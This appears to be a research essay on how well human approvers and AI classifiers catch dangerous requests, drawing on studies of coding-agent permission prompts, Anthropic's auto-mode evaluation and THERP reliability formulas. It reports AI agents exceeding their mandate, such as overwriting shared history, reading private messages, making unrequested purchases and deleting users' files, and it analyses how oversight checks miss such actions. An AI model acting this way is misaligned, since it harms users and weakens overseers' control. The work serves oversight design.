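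Later work has mostly found the opposite. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists, in US airport security officers and in drivers, who are more likely to miss road hazards when hazards are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* likewise concludes that training doesn't make radiologists or security officers immune to the effect.

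Wolfe and colleagues tested newly trained airport officers. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the officers searched X-rays of five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. Weapons were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The officers found a larger share of the weapons in the fourth set, and they kept some of this improvement in the fifth, when weapons were rare again. Practice might explain part of the improvement, since these sets came last. New officers may also be more affected by rarity than experienced ones, or less affected if they haven't yet learned how seldom a real bag contains a bomb.

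*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates from actual work as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners. These figures alone don't measure the prevalence effect, because a tumour may be faint and a tester may have hidden a weapon well. To attribute misses to rarity, researchers have to show the same people similar targets and vary how often the targets appear.

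Expertise probably helps, because an expert can see differences that a volunteer can't. In the worked example, this moves the two averages further apart. But expertise doesn't change how rare dangerous requests are, and an expert has had more time to learn that they are rare. The time an expert spends looking may matter as much as her knowledge. Airport screeners spend three to five seconds on a bag, and an approver who gives each request a few seconds works more like a screener than a radiologist.

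## How well people review the actions of AI agents

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and changes software, often on the programmer's own computer. A programmer who leaves one working all day may get more approval requests than the finance director gets in a month. Nearly all are routine, and they tend to arrive while she is busy with something else. Programmers are easier to study than finance directors, because researchers can show them a dangerous request without risk that it will be carried out.

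### How an agent asks permission

Suppose the programmer asks an agent to find out why a test is failing. The language model behind the agent writes out a step, such as reading a file or running a command, but can't carry it out itself. A surrounding program called the harness does that and returns the result. The model then chooses the next step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with hundreds of these steps.

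The harness can stop before any step and show a permission prompt, a message that lets the programmer allow or deny one action. The agent is then the requester and the programmer is the approver. In Manual mode, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, shows a permission prompt before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

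A cautiously designed harness produces many approval prompts because it often can't determine which steps are harmless. Its own file-reading tool is predictable, but a shell command can do almost anything, and the harness can check only the command's text. A filter that blocks the usual command for deleting files won't block a short Python program that deletes the same files. An ordinary command to build a program can run hidden code that reads the user's passwords. Some harnesses confine the agent to a sandbox, where it can reach only certain files, but sandboxes also block legitimate work such as running tests. The harness then prompts the user for permission to run the command again outside the sandbox.

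Users can reduce the number of prompts by writing rules that let some kinds of command run without approval. In June 2026 about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written such a rule, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of the rules let the agent run any Python program, which allows it to do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks turned off.

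### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users approve by reflex. As with wire transfers, the approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because nearly all the requests may be harmless.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This comparison with commands is more telling because it suggests that the same people do object to some requests. A plan describes a whole piece of work in ordinary language and comes up less often than a command. But some of the gap in rejection rates probably arises because people more often have a reason to object to a plan. A programmer may reject a safe plan because she would rather build the feature another way, whereas few people have strong views on how an agent lists the contents of a folder.

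### A dangerous command among routine ones

Measuring the miss rate requires knowing which requests are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the prompt's text had changed.

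The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. With this many testers, chance could have moved that figure by only about two percentage points either way. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier stopped 937, or 89 per cent, and the testers caught only six of the 116 that it let through.

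Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the start. Even early in a session, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so declining attention during the session can explain only a small part of the misses.

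The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no files to lose, so some may have noticed the danger and approved the command anyway, thinking it could only damage a test environment. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. It is hard to say which effect is larger, but a programmer guarding her own work could well do better than 13.6 per cent.

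Anthropic was also assessing its own product, just before making it the default for most subscribers. A classifier that works from a written list of dangerous actions should do well on commands that are "clearly dangerous". Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes a harder test from March 2026, which used 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed about nine of them, or 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be roughly 9 to 30 per cent.

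In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, for example, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic had also chosen to accept some misses in return for fewer false refusals. A quick first stage missed 6.6 per cent of the 52 actions, but it blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones. A slower second stage, which rechecked whatever the first had blocked, cut false refusals to 0.4 per cent but raised the miss rate to 17 per cent.

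The August study gives no false refusal rate for the testers or the classifier, so the classifier may have caught more simply by refusing more. This is unlikely, because auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions in March, while users refuse about 3 per cent of all prompts. Even if the classifier has become somewhat stricter since then, refusing more often can hardly explain the gap between 89 and 13.6 per cent.

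### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. An AI model graded the worst harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting records from a live database. Harm of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

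Users chose their own mode, so this comparison wasn't randomised. In March Anthropic had told them that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Anyone who followed this advice would have used manual approval for work on live databases, where serious harm is easiest to cause. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety system flagged. If it flagged more trivial problems in auto mode, the share with serious harm would fall even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

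Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that a live service runs on). The stated aim of its study was to find out whether auto mode is at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". The study didn't test more careful reviewers, such as an engineer who looks hard at two changes a week.

### Eighteen requests in plain language

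People did much better in a smaller study with a different set-up. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's requests and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

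One group approved or refused every action. A second had automated review, in which a model either allowed an action or referred it to the participant. The model referred all seven excess actions, so participants decided them all. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

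| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excess actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Excess actions approved when the participant was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the share of excess actions stopped was 20.1 percentage points lower in the group with rules than in the group that approved each action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points lower than in the group with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The smaller gap between the other two groups could easily be due to chance. Rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time.

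The rules protected people so poorly because most of them only required the agent to ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 excess actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133 when asked. Every action involving private information was excess, so a "never" rule would have stopped them all without blocking anything necessary, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants couldn't have known this when they set the rule, and "ask" must have looked like the cautious choice.

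It is less clear why this group approved more when asked. People who chose "never" for private information got no prompts about it, so those prompts went to the more permissive participants. But that can't explain why more excess actions went through overall. Perhaps having written the rules made people feel that the assistant was already under control. Yan can't identify the cause, and the groups differed in several ways at once. Yan also added participants to the group with rules after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them.

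Some approvals weren't really mistakes. In the group that approved each action, 88 per cent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people would be glad of it. Excluding that call, the group stopped 68 per cent of the excess actions. In 21 per cent of cases, it let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, from which a burglar could infer that the house was empty.

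### Why the two studies differ

People stopped 60 per cent of the unwanted actions in Yan's study and 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's when they had to approve or reject each action. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, while some of Anthropic's testers answered more than 50. Session length can't be the main reason for the gap, though, because Anthropic's testers caught only 17 per cent even early on.

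A bigger difference is how common the unwanted actions were. They made up 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's study, while Anthropic's had one in a whole session. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If the share of bad requests fell from 7 in 18 to 1 in 50, the finance director in the worked example would miss 83 per cent of them instead of 22 per cent, even with the best possible threshold.

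Yan's prompts were also easier to read, because they described each action in a plain sentence with the recipient, the data or the amount of money. Anthropic's testers had to work out what a command would do, and they were in the middle of a coding job. Yan's participants had no other task and spent about eight seconds on each decision. Because the two studies differ in all these ways at once, nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

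A laboratory study suggests that poor evidence can cause reviewers to miss many faults even when faults are common. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each do six tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks despite a hidden defect. In another third, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the fault. The programmers readily dealt with the visible faults but fixed only 28 of 71 hidden ones. When they missed a hidden defect, they usually rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

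A visible defect made the programmers more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty. Still, a dangerous command is more like a hidden defect than a visible one, because nothing goes wrong until after the programmer has approved it.

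### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which coding agents damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. They counted problems with the user's review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions go ahead automatically, often in "YOLO mode", where the agent never asks for approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't tell the user what she needed to know. Some reports fell into both groups.

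Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced one unreadable approval prompt after a user asked it to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, stopped with an error message if it didn't, made the one-line change and then searched the file for both words. Short prompts can be just as unhelpful. A request to run a set-up script by name looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains.

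These reports can't show how often approval fails, because people post about the agent that wiped their drive but seldom about the prompt that stopped one. They do show that an approver can fail by switching the prompts off, and that careful reading helps little if the prompt doesn't reveal what the command will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that actions that are each acceptable alone can together do something the user has forbidden.

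### What programmers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skim them and 20.6 per cent approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

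About three-quarters of them also said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, and 61.7 per cent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. This is a sensible way to ration attention if people really do it, but the answers are self-reports from volunteers, and Anthropic's testers mostly approved a clearly dangerous command.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64 per cent said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes were almost as likely to say this (61 per cent) as those who don't (67 per cent). Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent said they often approve actions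 this way, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. This may be because heavy users hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents.

Records of actual reviews show a similar drift, though for finished code instead of single actions. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that agents had proposed to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments as they gained experience. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely reason, partly because comments fell. But they did not measure the quality of the code, and better code would also attract more approvals and fewer comments.

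### The dispute over approving each action

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register in June 2026 that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start out doing it well but "pretty quickly" do it badly. He compares them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false alarms, eventually miss a real emergency. According to The Next Web's report on his remarks, Amazon instead forbids certain destructive actions outright, caps what each agent may do and sets narrower limits for each task. The person who deployed the agent is responsible for what it does. IBM has warned that putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", presumably because the person who approved the action gets the blame for a decision she had no real chance to make.

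For routine commands, the evidence mostly supports Brandwine. Anthropic's study found a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. The study has real weaknesses, but they would have to be enormous for the true rate to be good. The surveys and damage reports also fit his account that people stop reading the prompts or switch them off.

The case for keeping human approval is strongest for a few consequential actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon itself added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after a series of outages, although the company said that only one incident directly involved AI tools. This is consistent with Brandwine's argument, because a senior engineer who examines a finished change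 can read all of it and ask questions, unlike someone answering a prompt every few seconds.

People on both sides could therefore agree to stop asking about routine commands, but they would still have to settle whether people review well when asked only about important actions. Yan's automated review partly tests this. It removed eight harmless prompts, which raised the share of excess actions among the rest from 39 to 70 per cent, yet participants stopped no more of the excess actions than people who saw all 18 prompts. These were small matters in a simulation, however. An engineer whose own database is at stake might respond differently, but nobody seems to have tested that.

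Someone or something also has to decide which actions are important enough to ask about. If a classifier decides, the person never sees the dangerous actions it wrongly lets through. If users decide by writing rules, many will probably choose "ask" for nearly everything, as Yan's participants did, which would bring back most of the prompts.

Holding people responsible afterwards works best for damage that someone can repair. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 40 per cent of the cases with a known outcome were unrecoverable, and nobody can take back a leaked password. A person or a machine has to check actions like these beforehand. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself, which is harder to do by reflex than clicking "allow".

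## How much a second approver adds

Suppose the county requires both the finance director and the deputy treasurer to approve every wire. A bad wire now gets through only if both of them miss it. In the ideal case, the two approvers are independent, meaning the deputy is equally likely to miss a bad wire whether or not the director misses it. If each misses a share m of bad wires, the share that both miss is then m × m, or m².

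If two people each miss 10 per cent of bad wire transfers, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1 per cent. But the testers in Anthropic's study missed 86.4 per cent of the dangerous commands. Two independent approvers with that miss rate would together miss about 75 per cent.

The deputy catches the same share of the bad requests the director misses as she would of any others. If each of them misses 10 per cent, she stops nine in ten of the director's misses, and one bad request in a hundred gets through. If each misses 86.4 per cent, she stops about one in seven, and about 75 in a hundred get through. She catches slightly more in the second case, about 12 per hundred bad requests against 9, because the director leaves her so many more to find.

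Each extra approver adds little when approvers miss most of what matters. The classifier in the same study caught 89 per cent of the commands. Beating that would take 16 people with the testers' miss rate, each independently checking every command.

### Dependence between approvers

In practice, two approvers are rarely independent. A deputy may trust the director's judgement, or both may be tired at the end of the financial year. Dependence is how much more likely a second check is to miss something when the first has missed it.

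The nuclear industry has had formulas for this since 1980, when the draft of Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* set out a method, known as THERP, for estimating how often plant staff make mistakes. The final version came out in 1983. THERP has five levels of dependence. In the table, N is the second person's ordinary miss rate, and the last three columns assume that both people have the same miss rate.

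| Dependence | Second person's miss rate after a first miss | Both miss, if each misses 1% | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 86.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01% | 1% | 74.6% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06% | 1.45% | 75.2% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15% | 2.3% | 76.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 80.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1% | 10% | 86.4% |

One way to understand the formulas is to imagine that the deputy simply repeats some of the director's misses and checks the rest independently. With high dependence she repeats half, so her miss rate on the wires the director missed is ½ × 1 + ½ × N, or (1 + N)/2. With moderate dependence she repeats one in seven, and with low dependence one in twenty.

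Dependence raises the joint miss rate by the largest factor when the approvers are good. If each misses 1 per cent, even low dependence makes the joint rate six times as high as it would be if they were independent. If each misses 86.4 per cent, low dependence hardly changes the joint rate. Under the same formulas, a deputy whose dependence is high can at best halve the number of bad wires that get through, however careful she is. An office with careful staff may therefore gain more by making the two checks independent than by training the second checker to be more careful.

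Swain and Guttmann expect two checks to be more dependent when they are close together in time and place, and when the people doing them are similar in status, training and responsibility. Dependence can also vary with the kind of mistake. In their example, a man who checks his tax return by adding up a column in the same order as before is likely to repeat his mistake. If he redoes the whole return the next day without looking at the first attempt, his arithmetic should be practically independent, but he will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way.

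### The evidence behind the formulas

The fractions in the formulas are judgements. Swain and Guttmann placed low, moderate and high dependence about 5, 15 and 50 per cent of the way from independence to certain failure because the results seemed believable. They had tried a logarithmic scale, but it gave joint error rates they thought too low to be realistic. They had also tried 25, 50 and 75 per cent, but that left too large a gap between zero and low dependence. They called the final figures "interim values" and advised analysts to use real data wherever there were any.

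The handbook describes one relevant experiment, by Harris and Chaney, in which experienced inspectors at an electronics plant checked the same products repeatedly. The first inspection found 45 per cent of the defects, and the next two each found about another 15 per cent of the total. If the inspections had been equally good and independent, the second would have found about 25 per cent. Instead it missed roughly 40 of every 55 defects that the first had left, or 73 per cent. This falls between the 61 per cent that the handbook's formulas give for moderate dependence and the 78 per cent they give for high dependence.

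Swain and Guttmann thought checkers in a real plant would do worse, because the inspectors knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge. For routine work, they recommend assuming high dependence between successive checkers and giving no credit for a third.

More recent data are inconclusive. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) note that analysts have used the formulas unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park estimated dependence for eight pairs of steps that student operators carried out while starting up a simulated reactor. The estimates ranged from about 20 to 100 per cent, compared with 5, 14 and 50 per cent for the handbook's three middle levels.

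These estimates are probably too high. Yang and Park assumed that, without dependence, a student would fail the later step only once in a thousand attempts, yet students failed the earlier steps between 6 and 33 per cent of the time. In one pair of steps, five students failed the earlier step and one of them also failed the later one. If students ordinarily fail that later step one time in five, we would expect the same result from independent steps. Each pair also had only one or two double failures, and both steps were done by the same person, whereas a second approver checks someone else's work.

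Analysts can also misuse the formulas. *Lessons Learned from Dependency Usage in HERA* (Whaley, Boring and colleagues, 2007) points out that the handbook's guidance covers parts of a single task, but analysts often apply it to separate tasks. Some assume dependence without checking for a reason, which makes the estimated error rates too high. But appointing a different person doesn't guarantee independence. Whaley and colleagues warn that a second checker who shares the operator's mindset isn't independent, and that a shared misunderstanding can link errors by different crews years apart.

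The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has developed a newer method that drops the five levels. Analysts using it check, among other things, whether the first failure changes how people understand the situation or uses up something they need for the later task. The NRC asked for public comments on the guidance in a notice, *Research Information Letter Report* (2025).

The old formulas are still useful for seeing how much a conclusion depends on the approvers' independence. If two approvers are worth having at a joint miss rate of 1 per cent but not at 5.5 per cent, the county needs to find out how dependent they are before relying on them.

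### Requests that are hard for everyone

Two approvers' mistakes can be dependent even if the approvers have never met. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why, using computer programs that different people write to the same specification. Engineers had hoped such programs would fail independently, so that a system could run several and outvote the faulty ones. The same mathematics applies to people approving requests.

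Take one bad wire, and let h be the share of all possible approvers who would miss it. If the county picks two approvers at random and they never communicate, the chance that both miss this wire is h². The joint miss rate is the average of h² over all bad wires. Since the variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average,

joint miss rate = m² + variance of h,

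where m, the average of h, is the ordinary miss rate. The variance can't be negative, so two approvers drawn from the same group do as well as m² only if every bad wire is equally hard to spot. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely for most software, and it is surely unlikely for wires. A payment to a misspelt company is much easier to catch than one to the right company at a plausible new account number.

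Suppose eight in ten bad wires are easy to spot, and approvers miss 2.5 per cent of them. The other two in ten are hard, and approvers miss 40 per cent. The average miss rate is 10 per cent, so if their misses were independent, two approvers would both miss 1 per cent of bad wires. But they both miss 0.06 per cent of the easy wires and 16 per cent of the hard ones, which comes to 3.25 per cent overall. Nearly all the wires that get past both are hard ones.

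This can be converted to the handbook's scale. If the deputy repeats a share d of the director's misses, the joint miss rate is m² + d × m(1 − m). Comparing this with Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives

d = variance of h / (m(1 − m)).

In the example, d is 0.0225/0.09, or a quarter, which lies between moderate and high dependence. This dependence arises without anyone copying or trusting anyone else. Harris and Chaney's results may have a similar explanation, since by the sixth inspection the inspectors were finding practically nothing new. Perhaps they had stopped expecting defects, or hardly anyone could see the ones that remained.

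Yan's study of people supervising an AI assistant gives some idea of how much difficulty varies between real requests. People who decided on every action approved 40 per cent of the unwanted ones on average, but 88 per cent of them approved the phone call to the airport and only 21 per cent approved the public post about the user's travels. Even if the other five unwanted actions were equally hard to judge, two people from this group would both approve about 20 per cent of the unwanted actions, compared with 16 per cent if their approvals were independent. However, some of this variation reflects what people want rather than how hard the danger is to see.

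Keeping the director's decision from the deputy therefore removes only part of the dependence. It stops her from copying him, but wires that are hard for him will still tend to be hard for her. To reduce the remaining dependence, the county needs a second check whose difficult cases are different. For instance, the deputy could phone the contractor on a number already on file while the director reviews the screen. The variance in the formula is then replaced by the covariance between the difficulties of the two checks, which can be close to zero, or even negative if the wires that are hard for one check tend to be easy for the other.

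The independence of two good approvers is hard to confirm by testing. If each misses 1 per cent of bad wires, both should miss the same one about once in 10,000 if they are independent, and about once in 1,700 with low dependence. The county would have to plant thousands of fake wires to tell these rates apart. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, make a similar argument about software that must almost never fail. They conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

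### A person behind an automated check

Anthropic's study makes it possible to calculate what a person would add to a much better check, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands.

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They caught 6, or 5 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent overall. Perhaps both missed some commands because those commands didn't look dangerous.

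Six cases out of 116 is a small count, so the true share could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent. If the misses were independent, the chance of so low a count would still be less than one in a hundred. But these figures treat every command as a separate case. If many testers saw the same few commands, the 116 misses may come from only a handful of different commands, and the evidence for dependence would be weaker.

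The main practical result doesn't depend on that count. Together the testers and the classifier caught 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, only 6 more than the classifier alone. Even if their misses had been independent, the total would have been only about 953, because the testers missed too many commands to add much to a check that already caught 89 per cent. Adding the classifier to the testers, by contrast, raises the total from 143 to 943.

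The handbook's scale is misleading here. When the classifier has missed, the testers' miss rate rises from 86.4 to 94.8 per cent, which is 62 per cent of the way to certain failure and so beyond high dependence. When a tester has missed, the classifier's miss rate rises only from 11.0 to 12.1 per cent, which is less than low dependence. Both calculations use the same 110 joint misses. When two checks differ greatly in quality, the level of dependence is little help in judging the value of adding one of them unless we also know how good that check is.

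The calculation also combines decisions that the testers and the classifier made separately. A person who knew a classifier had already allowed a command might check it less carefully, which would make even six extra catches an optimistic estimate.

### When two approvers miss more than one

So far we have assumed that adding a second approver doesn't change either approver's miss rate. But the director may give a wire less thought if she knows the deputy will also look at it, and the deputy may do the same. If this raises each one's miss rate from m to r, their combined miss rate is r², provided their misses are independent. The two of them then do worse than a single approver with miss rate m if r is greater than the square root of m.

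| Miss rate of one approver working alone | Each person's break-even miss rate, if independent | Each person's break-even miss rate, with high dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 10% | 32% | 17% |
| 86.4% | 93% | 91% |

If a director working alone misses 10 per cent of bad wires, and a deputy is added whose errors are independent of the director's, each would have to miss more than three times that share before the county was worse off. With high dependence, each would only have to miss just over 17 per cent. The county can't be worse off if either still misses only 10 per cent, because a bad wire gets through only when both miss it.

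If catches are proportional to the time spent checking, two approvers who split one person's time will catch fewer bad wires than that person would alone. Suppose a single approver catches a share c of bad wires, and two independent approvers each spend half as long and catch c/2. Together they catch c − c²/4, which is always less than c because they sometimes catch the same wire. If c is 90 per cent, the pair catches only 70 per cent. The first half-minute spent on a wire probably reveals more than the second, so an approver who spends half as long may still catch much more than half as many. But the county should expect to pay for more checking time in total if it wants a second approver to help.

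Swain and Guttmann doubted that operators get careless enough to cancel the benefit of having a checker, and knew of no such case in the kind of work they studied. If the checker misses 10 per cent of the operator's mistakes, the operator would have to make more than ten times as many before the plant was worse off. This margin depends on a fairly good checker. The handbook gives a miss rate of 50 per cent for some checkers, such as a colleague who reads out the instructions and watches the work. In that case, the benefit would disappear if the operator made twice as many mistakes.

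The county can also weaken the rule by letting any two of three officials approve a wire. This helps when someone is on holiday, but it gives a bad wire more chances of approval. If all three see every wire and miss bad ones independently at rate m, at least two will approve a bad wire with probability 3m² − 2m³. At a miss rate of 10 per cent, this is 2.8 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a fixed pair. At a miss rate of 86.4 per cent, it is 95 per cent, which is worse than a single approver. Eckhardt and Lee found the same problem when a majority vote decides the output of several programs. If more than half of all possible programs would fail on a given input, adding more programs makes a wrong majority more likely on that input.

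### The cost in false refusals

Requiring both people's consent also lets either of them stop a good payment. If each wrongly refuses a share f of good wires, independently of the other, together they stop a share 2f − f². Two approvers who each refuse 3 per cent would stop 5.9 per cent, nearly twice as many as one approver would. Absences combine in the same way, so if each approver is unavailable one day in ten, at least one is away on 19 days in a hundred.

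The deputy adds fewer false refusals when her suspicions overlap with the director's. If they are suspicious of exactly the same wires, she adds no false refusals, but she also doesn't catch any additional bad wires.

Adding a second approver should therefore have to work better than making a single approver stricter. In the earlier worked example, a director with a threshold of 1 missed 16 per cent of bad wires and refused 16 per cent of good ones. Two independent approvers could together miss the same share of bad wires with a more relaxed threshold of about 1.7. Each would miss 40 per cent of bad wires and refuse 4 per cent of good ones, so together they would refuse about 8 per cent of good ones. In a thousand wires with ten bad ones, they would hold up about 79 good payments, compared with 157 for the single director.

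The pair does better because each person forms a separate impression of the wire, and a good wire that looks odd to one may look normal to the other. If both rely on the same few details on the same screen, their impressions will be similar and most of this advantage will disappear. Better evidence could help more than a second person. If the screen also showed the contractor's old account number, as in the earlier example, a single director with a threshold of 3 would miss 16 per cent of bad wires, the same share as the pair, while refusing only about one good wire in 700.

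## When the second checker follows the first

Suppose the director misses a false account number and the wire goes to the deputy treasurer. She may miss the number too because the director has told her what to expect, because she trusts the director's judgement more than her own, or because she thinks an already approved wire needs less of her time. The first two reasons make her repeat the director's mistakes, the kind of dependence the handbook's formulas describe. The third raises her miss rate on every wire.

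### Being told what to expect

*Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the medication-safety institute ISMP, describes a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial, says that this is 5 units of insulin and asks a colleague to check it. In this primed check, the colleague already knows what answer to expect, and people tend to see what they expect. If the doctor ordered 15 units, the colleague may confirm that the syringe holds 5 and never look at the order. In an independent check, the colleague would read the order, work out the dose and measure the contents of the syringe before hearing the nurse's result.

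Most approval systems prime the approver by design. A wire reaches the deputy with the payee, account number and amount already filled in. To check it independently, she would have to work out from the contract and the invoice what the county owes and to which account before opening the request. This takes much longer, and people may not want to check independently anyway. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners thought independence was essential to a double check, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together.

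Some experimental evidence suggests that checking together is worse. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for trains on the wrong route. Independent checking was more accurate than collaborative checking. Participants were also more accurate when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse it. Interruptions made no measurable difference, unlike in many of the experiments on single workers. The study compared two kinds of double check, so we can't use it to judge how much either improves on a single check.

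### Deferring to a colleague

A deferential checker may notice the error and approve the request anyway. ISMP lists deference to authority and excessive trust in the first person among the common reasons double checks fail. If the deputy reports to the director, rejecting a wire means telling her boss that he was wrong. Hiding his decision until she has made hers helps, but she can still back down when they compare answers.

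The second checker can also sway the first. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) gave nurses a simulated patient and planted errors in the medication. In some pairs, the first nurse voiced a concern and the second wrongly reassured or hurried her, though she might have acted on her doubt if she had been working alone.

Airlines have taken this problem seriously for decades. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the field of cockpit resource management to the realisation that some relationships of authority between two pilots are safer than others.

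### Easing off because someone else is checking

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one done alone. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured it in 36 people, nearly all of them students, who ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to monitor an automatic system. They could verify each of its 144 decisions by looking up two readings. Some participants worked alone. Others believed that the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same system, and that only the pair's combined result would count.

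People working alone fully verified 112 decisions on average, and people with a partner verified 85 each. Together, the two partners covered 125. This was not significantly more than one person alone, although with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a real gain. The gap between people working alone and those with partners widened during the session, as the first group came to verify slightly more decisions and the second slightly fewer.

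If both partners had worked as hard as the people on their own, and had independently chosen which decisions to verify, they would have covered about 137 decisions. By easing off, they lost roughly half of the gain from having a second person. Each partner skipped 41 per cent of the decisions, compared with 22 per cent for someone alone. If partners skip decisions independently, the pair would have done worse than one person only if each had skipped more than 47 per cent.

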